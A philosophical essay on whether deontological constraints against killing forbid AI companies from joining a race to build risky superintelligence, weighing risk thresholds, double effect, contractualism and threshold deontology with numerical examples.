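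Foot mostly sides with those who permit the killing. In one of her examples, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with his head inside, trapping a party of explorers as floodwater rises. If they do nothing, he will drown along with them, so she thinks they may use their stick of dynamite to blow him out of the way. But she adds that such certainties hardly ever exist in real life. Two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate their cabin boy because they believed they would all starve otherwise, and rescue came not long afterwards.

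Even people who largely agree with Pace can accept some killings of this kind. One of them thought it tragic but right to shoot a civilian who ignores warnings and is about to walk into a minefield where other people are standing. The civilian will probably die anyway and will endanger the others.

None of this helps AI companies as much as it may seem to, because hardly anyone thinks extinction is certain if they stay out. Take the thread's figures of 15% for a careful company and 30% for a careless one, and suppose for simplicity that only one company ever builds the system and that the two risks are independent. There is then a 4.5% chance that both companies' systems would be fatal, in which case the careful company kills people who were going to die anyway. There is a 10.5% chance that only the careful company's system would be fatal. So 70% of the danger the careful company creates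 is a danger of killing people who would otherwise have lived.

This fraction falls if the two systems are likely to fail for the same reasons, and reaches zero if the careless company's system would fail whenever the careful company's does. That may be nearly true, since all the companies use similar methods. But a company that relied on this would be admitting that its carefulness makes a difference in only some of the ways things could go wrong.

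On the other side, there is a 25.5% chance that the careful company saves everyone from a system that would have killed them. A consequentialist will subtract 10.5 from 25.5 and conclude that taking part lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. But many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so killing people is worse than letting them die. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad will still want the company to take part, since twice 10.5 is 21, which is less than 25.5, but someone who thinks it is three times as bad will not, since three times 10.5 is 31.5.

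In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Joe Carlsmith objects that this distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the potential victims. If you are going to die, it is little comfort that somebody merely allowed it. A participant in Samin's thread asked a defender of Anthropic whether it made any difference which company's AI killed us. The question was a criticism of Anthropic, but it supports Nanda's position at least as much. If we don't care which company kills us, we should care only about the chance that one of them does, and in this case the careful company halves that chance.

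A deontologist may answer that the distinction is about what the company is entitled to do, which victims' preferences don't settle. Many deontologists think you may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they would not let you set a trolley moving toward the one to save the five. A company that builds a dangerous system is creating a new danger, in the hope of getting ahead of somebody else's, rather than redirecting one that already exists.

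Pace was also suspicious of the assumption that the danger will exist anyway. A general convinced that war is inevitable, who thinks only about how quickly it will end, will never take responsibility for starting one. Jim's captain would have shot the captives even if Jim had never come to town, but AI companies build the technology partly because other companies are building it.

### When the people at risk are also the people protected

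Each captive has a self-interested reason to want Jim to accept. Each is certain to die if he refuses, but has a 5% chance of dying if he accepts and chooses at random. Accepting therefore improves every captive's chance of survival, although one of them will die for the others.

Nozick's B has no such reason to agree, because B loses everything and the other three gain. The same is true of anyone a surgeon might kill for organs or a judge might frame to calm a mob. Even the victim of Pace's assassin, who loses little, dies for somebody else's benefit.

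In the AI race, by contrast, the careful company and its rivals all endanger everyone. If the company's participation really lowers the total risk, it lowers the risk to the same people the company endangers. Extinction makes this even clearer, because if the system kills everyone, nobody survives to benefit from other people's deaths.

This matters because Nozick's main argument for side constraints is about sacrificing one person for another's gain. If everyone's chance of dying falls from 30% to 26%, nobody is in B's position. A rule against using people doesn't seem to apply either. Defenders of such a rule ask whether the plan depends on the victim. A transplant surgeon who kills a healthy patient needs that patient's organs, while a careful AI company's plan works best if nobody dies.

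There may be exceptions. Someone who is 90 today would probably die of natural causes before a slow race produced anything dangerous. If the careful company's entry brings the technology forward by several years, it endangers that person's last years partly so that younger people can have a safer system later. Unless the technology would have extended their life, the older person is in something like B's position. So speeding up the race is bad apart from its effect on the total risk, because it endangers some people who get nothing in return.

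Deontologists have trouble with cases where an act improves everyone's prospects but is certain to leave someone worse off. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post, describes one from a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk. In the ordinary version, you can push one person off a bridge to stop a train from killing two others, and deontologists say that you shouldn't. In Kowalczyk's version, all three people are in suitcases and nobody knows who is where, so pushing the suitcase off the bridge lowers each person's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third.

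A deontologist who would push knows that if they opened the suitcases, they would find a particular person on the bridge and would then think it wrong to push, whoever it was. It seems odd that a push could be right only as long as you don't look. A deontologist who would refuse has to tell all three people that refusing protects their rights, even though each of them would rather take the better odds.

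*Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1*, on the same blog, describes a related case by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Mary can reduce one prisoner's torture by increasing another's half as much, and she can do the same in the other direction. A deontologist might object to each adjustment by itself, since it hurts one prisoner to help the other. But if each adjustment takes two units of pain from one prisoner and adds one to the other, making both leaves each prisoner one unit better off. It is hard to believe that Mary ought to make neither. The race is easier to defend than either of these cases, because the careful company never has to choose someone to make worse off. A deontologist who would push the suitcase has little reason to treat risk reduction as murder.

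Nozick saw that his argument had a gap, because a rule that forbids sacrificing one person for another does not forbid harming someone for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that to forbid this too, as he wanted, he would need rights that protect people's choices as well as their interests. On such a view, a stranger who forces medicine on you wrongs you even if it makes you more likely to live. This is essentially Pace's objection to the surgeon, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone gains at another's expense.

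We accept some risks of this sort when a public authority imposes them. Nanda's example was that some governments, as Nanda understood it, stretched their COVID-19 vaccine supplies by giving as many people as possible a first dose, which may have made resistant strains more likely to spread. This endangered largely the same people it protected, and few would compare it to murder. Nanda expected the reply that voters choose governments but not Anthropic, and answered that they don't choose vaccine manufacturers either. But the manufacturers were supplying a program that governments had approved, whereas AI companies decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

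### Deaths that nobody intends

Nanda also pointed out that Anthropic isn't trying to kill anyone. The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic theology, explains why this might matter. Under it, you may never intend an innocent person's death, either as a goal or as a means. But you may sometimes do something that you foresee will kill, if the act isn't wrong in itself and the good it does is important enough.

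Foot illustrates the difference by comparing the driver of a runaway tram, who steers away from five workers and toward one, with a judge who has an innocent man hanged because rioters will otherwise kill five hostages. In both cases, one person dies and five live. But if the worker jumps clear, the driver has no reason to kill him, whereas if the innocent man survives the hanging, the judge has to find another way to kill him. By this test, an AI company clearly does not intend anyone's death, because if it builds superintelligence and everybody lives, it has achieved what it hoped for.

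So the doctrine offers Nanda some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists who focus on intention can sometimes justify an act that merely risks deaths because it prevents other deaths. That would leave us comparing risks, as Nanda wants to do. Pace could still argue that building a doomsday machine is wrong in itself, and so fails one of the doctrine's conditions. But Pace and Nanda disagree about that claim, and the doctrine doesn't settle it.

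A lack of intention to kill excuses much less than it might seem to. Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. They did not intend anyone's death, and would presumably have been glad if every customer had recovered. We would still call them murderers, because earning a living is not nearly a good enough reason to poison people. An AI company that takes part in the race mainly for the money is in much the same position, except that it thinks its product will probably not kill anyone. It is also unclear whether a constraint against killing extends to acts that only might kill.

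A merchant selling deadly oil would have a real excuse, though, if a rival sold even deadlier oil and each bottle the merchant sold took one customer from the rival, because fewer people would die. But the excuse would be unconvincing if the merchant never told customers what was in the bottle.

Foot eventually concluded that intention explains rather little in these cases. She imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a certain gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move. The staff neither want the sixth patient to die nor gain anything from the death. It is still wrong to make the gas. She thinks this is because they would be injuring one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid.

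If this is the right explanation, AI companies can't excuse themselves just by saying they mean well. But the sixth patient, like B, is not among the people the staff are trying to save. Suppose instead that all six patients have a disease with a 30% chance of killing them. The gas will cure them all, but its fumes will spread through the hospital and give each of them a 15% chance of dying. Making the gas now looks like giving six people a risky medicine. The staff should certainly ask the patients first if they can. Not asking would be wrong, but in a different way from killing one patient to save five.

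### The versions that survive

The analogy works well against a company that has no good reason to think it lowers the risk, or that would take part even if it didn't, because the work is profitable. Such a company resembles the oil merchants, and its good intentions do little to excuse it.

The comparison with killing one person to save two fails if a company really does lower the risk for everyone, because nobody is in the position of the person killed, except perhaps those whom the company's haste endangers for other people's benefit. A deontologist can still object that the company is doing something dangerous to people who never agreed to it, and this objection remains serious even when the risk falls. But that is more like a surgeon operating without permission than like murder, and we might judge the company less harshly if it truly had no time to ask and no way to stop its competitors.

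A deontologist who cares mainly about what the company does, and who thinks killing is much worse than allowing death, can also object. They would rather accept a 30% chance that somebody else kills everyone than a 15% chance that the company does. That position is consistent but hard to justify to the people whose lives are at stake.

None of this undermines Pace's own reason for the rule, that we have a poor record of calculating consequences, because that reason doesn't depend on B. Murder serves as an example of an act we sensibly treat as off limits, and who gains or loses in a single case doesn't affect that. But if murder is only an example, its wrongness doesn't show that building this technology is wrong. Pace also needs to show that a rule against building it would work roughly as well as the rule against murder.

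## Whether a constraint covers imposing a risk

A murderer usually expects to kill someone, whereas a company that builds superintelligence at a 10% risk of extinction will, by its own estimate, probably kill nobody. So even if the constraint against killing is as firm as Pace thinks, we still need to know how it applies to acts that only might kill.

In the blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses this difficulty to defend building AI as capable as humans. Decker argues that deontologists can't oppose it without hypocrisy, because we all endanger other people every day, by driving to work or giving someone the flu. Decker also argues that once people argue about which numbers to believe, they have conceded the case to consequentialism. Decker is right that a rule against every risk of death would be absurd. But caring about numbers doesn't make anyone a consequentialist.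 You can think that a 10% chance of killing someone is far worse than a one-in-a-million chance, and still think it wrong to kill one person to save two.

### Any chance, certainty or a cut-off

The difficulty is worst for absolute constraints, which no amount of good can override. Suppose one such constraint forbids punishing a person you know to be innocent, and there is some probability that a particular defendant is innocent. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) describes three rules an absolutist could adopt: forbid the punishment whenever that probability is above zero, only when it is 100%, or whenever it is above some cut-off in between.

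If a constraint forbids even the smallest risk of harming an innocent person, courts can never convict anyone, and you can't drive a friend to the airport. If it applies only when the harm is certain, it hardly ever applies, and a company that was 99% sure its system would kill everyone could go ahead, provided that the possible benefits were large enough. So an absolutist who wants a usable rule will probably choose a probability above which imposing the risk is forbidden.

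Any particular cut-off looks arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks why the greatest acceptable chance of killing someone should be 0.1% and not 0.2% or 0.01%. The cut-off should presumably also depend on how many people might die. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the cut-off, of killing one person. You then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. If one cut-off applied to all cases, you would still be permitted to press it.

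Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a cut-off that isn't arbitrary. Suppose you have tickets to a game this afternoon but can't remember whether you promised to help a friend paint her house instead. If keeping promises matters more to you than any pleasure, the best result is to keep a promise you made, followed by enjoying the game having promised nothing, then painting the house having promised nothing, and finally breaking a promise. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting gives you at least as good a chance of the best result as the game gives you of the second best, and it can't lead to the worst. However good a result you hope for, painting is at least as likely to achieve it. So in simple cases like this one, you shouldn't take a risk of 50% or more of violating a constraint.

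This cut-off has a reason behind it, but it is so lax that a 10% risk of killing everyone would easily pass. Tarsney treats the cut-off as a minimum that deontologists may want to tighten, and concedes that a judge shouldn't stop worrying about punishing an innocent defendant just because the chance of innocence is 49%.

### The two skiers

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a problem for any cut-off. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory tells you to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

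Suppose the cut-off is 5% and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², about 7.8%, so you may not shoot both.

A deontologist might answer that we should judge each shot by itself. But suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet. Then there is only one act to judge, and its risk is 7.8%. It would be very strange if you were allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

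*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the cut-off by basing the constraint on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 4% chance that he is innocent, but not to the other skier's 4%. Neither chance reaches the cut-off, so you may shoot both, regardless of how many bullets you use.

Huemer objects that the problem returns when several risks fall on the same person, and that this reply makes it too easy to justify spreading a risk across many people. He imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a cut-off of 10%, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities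 has only a 10% chance of dying.

Tarsney suggests that absolutists should judge choices one at a time, and that the marksman who shoots both skiers with one bullet is still making two choices. This works as long as he could have shot just one of them. If he can only shoot both or neither, he is making a single choice, and the cut-off forbids shooting. Whether he may kill both skiers then depends on whether he had the option of killing only one. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks it may be the least bad position open to an absolutist.

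### Ten developers

The reply about individual objections doesn't help AI developers, because they all endanger the same people. Suppose ten developers each independently add a 1% chance of killing everyone. A 5% cut-off would permit each developer's risk, but the chance that at least one kills everyone is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Every person on Earth bears this whole risk and could reasonably object to it, but no single developer is responsible for more than a small part of it.

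One company could produce the same total by releasing ten systems with a 1% risk each. If the cut-off applies to each release separately, a company can take any total risk by splitting it into small enough steps. So we should at least add up the risks in a single company's plans. Huemer objects that adding up a person's risks leads to odd results in court, because a juror who had already convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would need stronger evidence next time. This objection is fair when the defendants are different people, but less convincing when a company plans to endanger the same eight billion people ten times.

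It is harder to say whether a developer should also count the risks that other developers take. Huemer points out that if every jury had to count the risks taken by all other juries, the standard of proof would rise toward certainty and the courts would have to stop convicting people. In our example, the first five developers bring the total risk to 4.9%, and the sixth brings it to 5.9%. If these risks all counted, the sixth would be acting wrongly by doing exactly what the first five did, only later. And a single reckless developer who took a 5% risk would use up the whole allowance, so no careful developer could permissibly add any risk.

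The ten could instead share the allowance equally, so that each could add a risk of about 0.5%. Governments manage some fisheries this way, by setting a total catch and giving each boat a quota. But somebody has to set the total and enforce the quotas, which no developer can do alone.

This choice affects the dispute between Pace and Nanda. In the earlier example, a careful company has a one-in-four chance of being first, its system has a 15% chance of killing everyone, and its entry lowers the total risk from 30% to about 26%. A 5% cut-off for each developer forbids the company to launch its system. Oddly, it doesn't forbid the company to enter the race, because at that stage the chance that its system will kill everyone is only 3.75% (a quarter of 15%). A 5% cut-off for the whole group gives the company no such reason to stay out, because the total is far too high either way and the company's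 entry lowers it. So Pace needs a rule that applies to each developer separately, but a cut-off of that kind permits the ten developers who add 1% each. Pace could avoid this problem by forbidding a type of machine instead of a level of risk.

Tarsney uses a larger group to argue against absolute constraints altogether. If you may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so, each with a different person at risk and a different ten to save, even though the chance that at least one innocent person will die is about 99.996%. If a thousand people may do it, surely one person may do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button. A few more small steps lead to the conclusion that you may do something certain to kill ten innocent people, whose names you know, in order to save ten thousand.

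Tarsney can't think of a reasonable way to deny the step from one person to a thousand, but it is easy to deny in the case of extinction. If a thousand developers each took an independent 1% risk of killing everyone, they would almost certainly kill everyone, including the people they hoped to help.

### Letting the constraint grow with the risk

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute constraints. If certainly violating a constraint counts against an act with some finite weight, then a 10% chance of violating it counts a tenth as much, so there is no need to choose a probability cut-off. You can drive to the airport because the chance of killing anyone is tiny. Shooting two skiers counts twice as heavily as shooting one, no matter how many bullets you use. On this view, killing people can still be much worse than letting them die.

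On this view, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people counts as heavily as killing 800 million for certain. Few ordinary reasons for building something could outweigh that. Preventing a greater danger might, but how much greater it has to be depends on how much worse killing is than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a constraint that lets you kill one innocent person only if you save at least a thousand. At that ratio, a company that runs a 10% risk of extinction would have to lower the risk from other sources by 10,000 percentage points, which is impossible because no risk can fall by more than 100. The largest risk the company could justify is 0.1%, and only if extinction were otherwise certain and its work were sure to remove that danger.

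If killing is only three times as bad as letting die, as in the earlier example, reducing the risk from other sources by 30 percentage points would be enough to justify imposing a 10% risk. Few deontologists specify the ratio.

Absolutists can copy this approach by capping the value of saving lives at, say, 100 units, however many lives are saved, and counting the killing of an innocent person as −1,000. It is then never right to kill someone for certain, but you may run up to a 10% risk of killing one person if you save enough others. This looks reasonable for a single victim, but if each further victim counts as much as the first, killing eight billion people counts as −8 trillion, and no benefit could justify more than a one in 80 billion chance of doing so. This view might even forbid playing outside, since one of Decker's examples of an everyday risk is that someone who does so may catch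 a disease that goes on to kill everyone. It would also forbid a company from building a system itself, even if doing so would cut the risk of extinction from 30% to one in a billion.

### Fair systems of risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks instead whether the people at risk are getting a fair deal. He thinks you may expose someone to a risk only if this is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving passes this test fairly well. Drivers endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to drive, the law limits how dangerously they may do it, and insurers pay for much of the damage.

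AI development doesn't currently pass this test. The companies put everyone at risk, but their owners and employees will receive much of the money. Most people in danger can't impose any comparable risk on the companies, and nobody limits the total risk. A company that caused human extinction would also have nobody left to compensate, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of what justifies useful but risky activities.

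Hansson's principle has the advantage of applying to the whole system, so we don't have to decide which of the ten developers went too far. But it is hard on the careful company. Lowering everyone's risk from 30% to 26% benefits everyone, but the company does this as part of a race that is not an equitable system. Read strictly, the principle forbids the company to take part until somebody has set up a better system. Until then, people would face a 30% risk instead of 26%, and they may not think this respects their rights.

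### What each person could reject

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and we may not add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. For instance, it would be wrong to let someone die to spare any number of people a mild headache.

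This view is hard to apply to risks. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines Johann Frick's attempt to do so. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million unvaccinated children, and three possible vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The third completely protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other thousand, whose names we know.

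Frick judges each option by the prospects it gives each person beforehand (ex ante). The second vaccine is best by this test, because if there were only one child, we would choose a 0.1% risk of death over certain paralysis. The third is worst, since a thousand children could complain that we were leaving them to certain death. Other contractualists judge by the results (ex post) and choose the first vaccine, because about a thousand children will die with the second vaccine too, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg.

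Under Frick's test, whether it is permissible to impose a 10% risk on eight billion people depends on the alternative. If others will build the technology at a greater risk, and the careful company's entry lowers the risk for everyone, nobody has a complaint against its entering. Everyone would be safer still if all developers followed a principle that forbade building, so a contractualist could reject a principle that lets them race. But that is a reason to stop the whole race, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer a 30% risk to a 26% risk.

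If nobody else is going to build superintelligence, a 10% risk that building it kills everyone takes an average of six years from a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left, though she may expect to gain something too. But suppose a child will die very soon unless superintelligence finds a cure. If nobody builds it, the child loses a 90% chance of living for perhaps another 70 years, or 63 years on average. Frick's test compares complaints one at a time, so the child's complaint could outweigh those of everyone else on Earth. It is hard to believe that helping one sick child could justify a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, which seems a good reason to consider how many people are affected.

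Rüger has a different objection. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose which boxes he shoots at. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, which are made of heavier glass, the hostages inside will survive but be permanently disfigured, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and only 9.52 if he shoots at the others. By Frick's test, you should then let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is opaque.

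This objection to Frick's test is a good one for vaccines, but not for extinction. If superintelligence kills everyone, there is no unlucky person we could have found by looking in the boxes. The case for judging by results is also weaker here, because the second vaccine will almost certainly leave some children dead, whereas an AI system with a 10% risk of extinction has a 90% chance of killing nobody. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that actually happen and the risks that people have to live under. On that view, we could all have a complaint against an AI company even if its system turned out to be harmless.

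### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that even a constraint that grows stronger with the risk would forbid driving to the shops. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other people, and some of them will conceive a child a moment later than they otherwise would. A different sperm fertilizes the egg, and a different child is born. That child will grow up to delay other people too. Over the centuries, your trip will lead to many fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and will prevent roughly as many.

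Consequentialists can let these effects cancel out. But if killing someone is much worse than letting someone die, the chance of killing someone outweighs a similar chance of saving someone. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of magic dice that are about as likely to kill someone as to save someone, in return for a dollar. Deontologists would presumably refuse to roll them. By the same reasoning, they should refuse to go shopping, or to do almost anything else except sit still, since a person who sits still mostly allows harm rather than doing it. This conclusion is absurd, so the argument, known as the paralysis argument, threatens the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

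One reply is that deontologists should forbid only intended harms, an idea that the 2021 blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* credits to David O'Brien. Driving to the supermarket would then be permissible, but deontologists would also have no special objection to AI companies, since they don't intend to kill anyone.

Another possible reply is that you don't do harm if it results from somebody else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that a less scrupulous competitor will otherwise make the sale. They think the trader should refuse. This case seems to count against AI companies that say others will build the technology anyway, but a careful company has a stronger excuse than the trader. It can claim to reduce the risk, whereas buying from this trader doesn't make the dictator kill fewer people.

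Charlotte Unruh gives a better reply, which D'Alessandro (2024) thinks is correct in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Unruh argues that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only if the act increases somebody's risk. As far as you can tell, your trip to the supermarket is no more likely to kill any particular person in the distant future than to save them. So it doesn't increase anyone's risk in that way, and you may go.

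MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar reply and reject it. Adapting a case by Kamm, they describe an ambulance whose computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if more than one patient on board would die as a result. Everyone in town might be safer with this ambulance, since anyone could be either a patient or a pedestrian. They still think it would be wrong for the town to buy it.

On Unruh's reply, the stricter rule against doing harm applies in full to an AI developer that creates a 10% risk of extinction where there was none before, because it increases everyone's risk. But if a careful developer's entry really does lower everyone's risk, its reason not to do harm is no stronger than its reason not to allow harm, which is roughly Nanda's view. A deontologist who relies on Unruh's reply to justify going shopping could therefore object to the careful developer only by disputing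 its numbers or on some other ground, such as the lack of consent. Someone who agrees about the ambulance could still object, but the ambulance kills a pedestrian to save its patients, and nobody benefits from extinction in that way.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising escape for deontologists is to work so hard for the good of future generations that the expected benefits outweigh the harms. They write that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Many deontologists would find this nearly as unattractive as sitting still.

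### Whose estimate counts

All of these approaches require an estimate of the risk, and people disagree enormously about how large the risk from AI is. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that contractualists should discount complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk as it appears to someone with limited knowledge. This proposal is less useful when nobody knows the objective risk.

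An example of Jackson's shows why what someone ought to do doesn't depend on the facts alone. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. Either B or C would have the best results, but she should clearly prescribe A. What she ought to do, in the sense useful to her, depends on either her beliefs or her evidence. These can differ, for instance if she has read the research carelessly.

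The May 2026 post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* defends basing prohibitions on the actor's beliefs with the example of a broken glass. A guest who smashes your glass on purpose breaks a rule against destroying your things, but a guest who drops it by accident does not. The post argues that if the prohibition on working for an AI company depended on the actual probability of harm, it would really be consequentialism. It adds that critics who think someone has the wrong beliefs about AI should say so rather than accuse that person of crossing a moral line.

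One commenter replied that rules exist to coordinate people who believe different things, so they have to apply even to people convinced that they give the wrong answer. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" would be almost worthless to a community if everyone could add exceptions based on their own judgment. The author answered that people already understand the commandment as a rule against murder, which has to be intentional, and that otherwise it would forbid driving.

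Two developers might be building much the same system, where one sincerely thinks it has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks the chance is 20%. If a rule forbids developers from building a system that they themselves believe has more than a 5% chance of killing everyone, the first may build it and the second may not. The rule would then stop only the developer who is worried about the danger. It would also give companies a reason not to look too carefully for problems, because finding one might oblige them to stop.

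A rule against building superintelligence at all would stop both developers. The first developer would think it silly, as many drivers do the speed limit on their own road. We fine drivers who speed anyway, but we don't treat them like people who deliberately run someone over. The commenters seem right that a rule can't coordinate people if it changes with their beliefs, as does the author that beliefs affect how much we should blame someone for breaking it.

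The first developer's belief is a weaker excuse than it may appear, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. We would not normally excuse a manufacturer who sincerely expected a product to kill eight million people.

How the developer arrived at 0.1% also matters. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but talks himself into sincerely believing that it will arrive. The ship sinks. Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

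A developer who has studied the arguments and can explain why Hinton and Hubinger are wrong is in a much better position than the shipowner, but one who never looked into them, or who stopped looking when the answer seemed likely to be expensive, is in much the same position as he is. This is a good reason to judge developers by the evidence they had or could easily have obtained, and not just by their beliefs.

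People with similar evidence about AI give very different estimates. A developer who says 0.1%, and knows that equally well-informed people say 10% or 20%, has some reason to move toward them. Suppose the developer averages the estimates of ten experts, nine of whom say 0.1% and one of whom says 50%. The average is about 5.1%, which is above the cut-off. Averaging therefore lets a single alarmed expert stop development, and optimists may object to this, but the alternative is to be nearly certain that this expert is wrong and to risk everyone's life on that judgment.

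A developer who estimates a 20% chance that their own work will cause extinction can't claim not to know about the risk, and has to justify the work by the danger from other developers. If killing is three times as bad as letting die, the work would have to reduce the risk from elsewhere by 60 percentage points. Few people in the industry think that risk is so high.

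## Whether extreme stakes lift the prohibition: the case of nuclear weapons

Many people who think Maria shouldn't lie to prevent two other lies would let her lie to save a life. Human extinction is a far greater loss than one life, so perhaps a company is morally permitted to build a dangerous technology if it is trying to save everyone.

Nanda pointed out that society has never had to deal with anything as extreme as doomsday machines, and did not want to assume that ordinary moral rules would still apply. Pace drew the opposite lesson. "When the stakes get high it is not time to start lying, cheating, killing," Pace wrote, or to start betting the human race on one's own judgment. Someone who would do these things when the stakes are high can't be trusted to keep the rules when it matters.

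### Constraints that give way

Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold only until enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a hidden nuclear device that will kill many people unless A tortures B, an innocent person. A threshold deontologist might say that A must not torture B to save two people but may do so to save a thousand. An absolutist says that A must not do so even to save a million. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but few philosophers want to go that far. Even Nozick, who developed the idea of side constraints, acknowledged that preventing a catastrophe might require exceptions.

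According to Michael Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. On this view, there is no good reason to set the threshold for justifying torture at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand.

Moore defends thresholds, and the lack of an exact number doesn't seem to refute them. Nobody becomes fit to vote at the moment they turn eighteen, but it still makes sense to let adults vote and not toddlers. Alexander has a better objection. If the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger, you may not torture B to save them. But if you put one more person in danger, you may torture B to save all thousand.

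AI companies could do something similar without meaning to. Suppose a careful company may build only once the danger from other developers reaches a certain level. If the company's own presence makes the others hurry, it helps create the emergency that permits it to build. A sensible threshold view would have to exclude any danger the company itself has caused.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold for overriding a prohibition from one that rises with the seriousness of the wrong. On the second view, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The entry also suggests that high enough stakes may remove permissions as well as constraints. Normally you may run a profitable business even if you could do more good another way. But if the stakes are high enough to lift the rule against building a doomsday machine, they are presumably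 high enough to lift your permission to put shareholders first. A company that cites an emergency to justify building the machine can't then cite commercial pressure as a reason not to slow down.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known account of such an emergency. He argues that a country may set aside the rule against killing civilians in a "supreme emergency", when defeat would mean the end of a civilization worth having. His example is Britain's bombing of German cities when it seemed the Nazis might win. A reviewer of a book on nuclear deterrence, writing in The New York Review of Books, calls Walzer's argument "immensely persuasive" but rejects it. Walzer thinks the bomber crews acted well and were also guilty of killing unjustly, and the reviewer finds it impossible to believe both.

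Walzer thought that the emergency, and the permission with it, ended long before the bombing reached its height, and that most of the German civilians it killed died without that excuse. Britain had built the bombers and trained the crews by the time the emergency passed, and it went on using them.

### When the forbidden act may cause the catastrophe

Extinction is an odd test of threshold deontology, the view that a moral prohibition gives way when the stakes are high enough, because the forbidden act may cause the catastrophe that is supposed to justify it. In the example of torturing one person to stop a bomb, the torture can't set off the bomb. Threatening more people therefore strengthens the case for torture, because the victim's suffering stays the same while the number of lives saved goes up.

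This doesn't work for AI, because raising the stakes raises the deaths caused in the same proportion as the deaths avoided. Suppose the earlier company, with a one-in-four chance of being first and a 15% risk against its rivals' 30%, enters the race and nobody hurries as a result. It cuts the risk its rivals pose by 7.5 percentage points and adds 3.75 points of its own. With eight billion people alive, that is 600 million deaths avoided on average and 300 million caused. With only eight thousand alive, it would be 600 avoided and 300 caused, which is still two people saved for each one killed.

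A fixed threshold for lifting the constraint has an absurd result. If saving a thousand lives is enough, then so is lowering the risk of extinction by one in eight million, since that saves a thousand lives on average, and any company could claim to do that. A threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong is more sensible, but it is very high for a company that may kill everyone.

A threshold deontologist should require both high stakes and an act that removes much more danger than it adds. Constraints normally forbid killing one person to save two, although such a trade is easier to accept when the act endangers the same people it protects. If the company's system had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the ratio would be 30 to 1, and many threshold deontologists might accept that.

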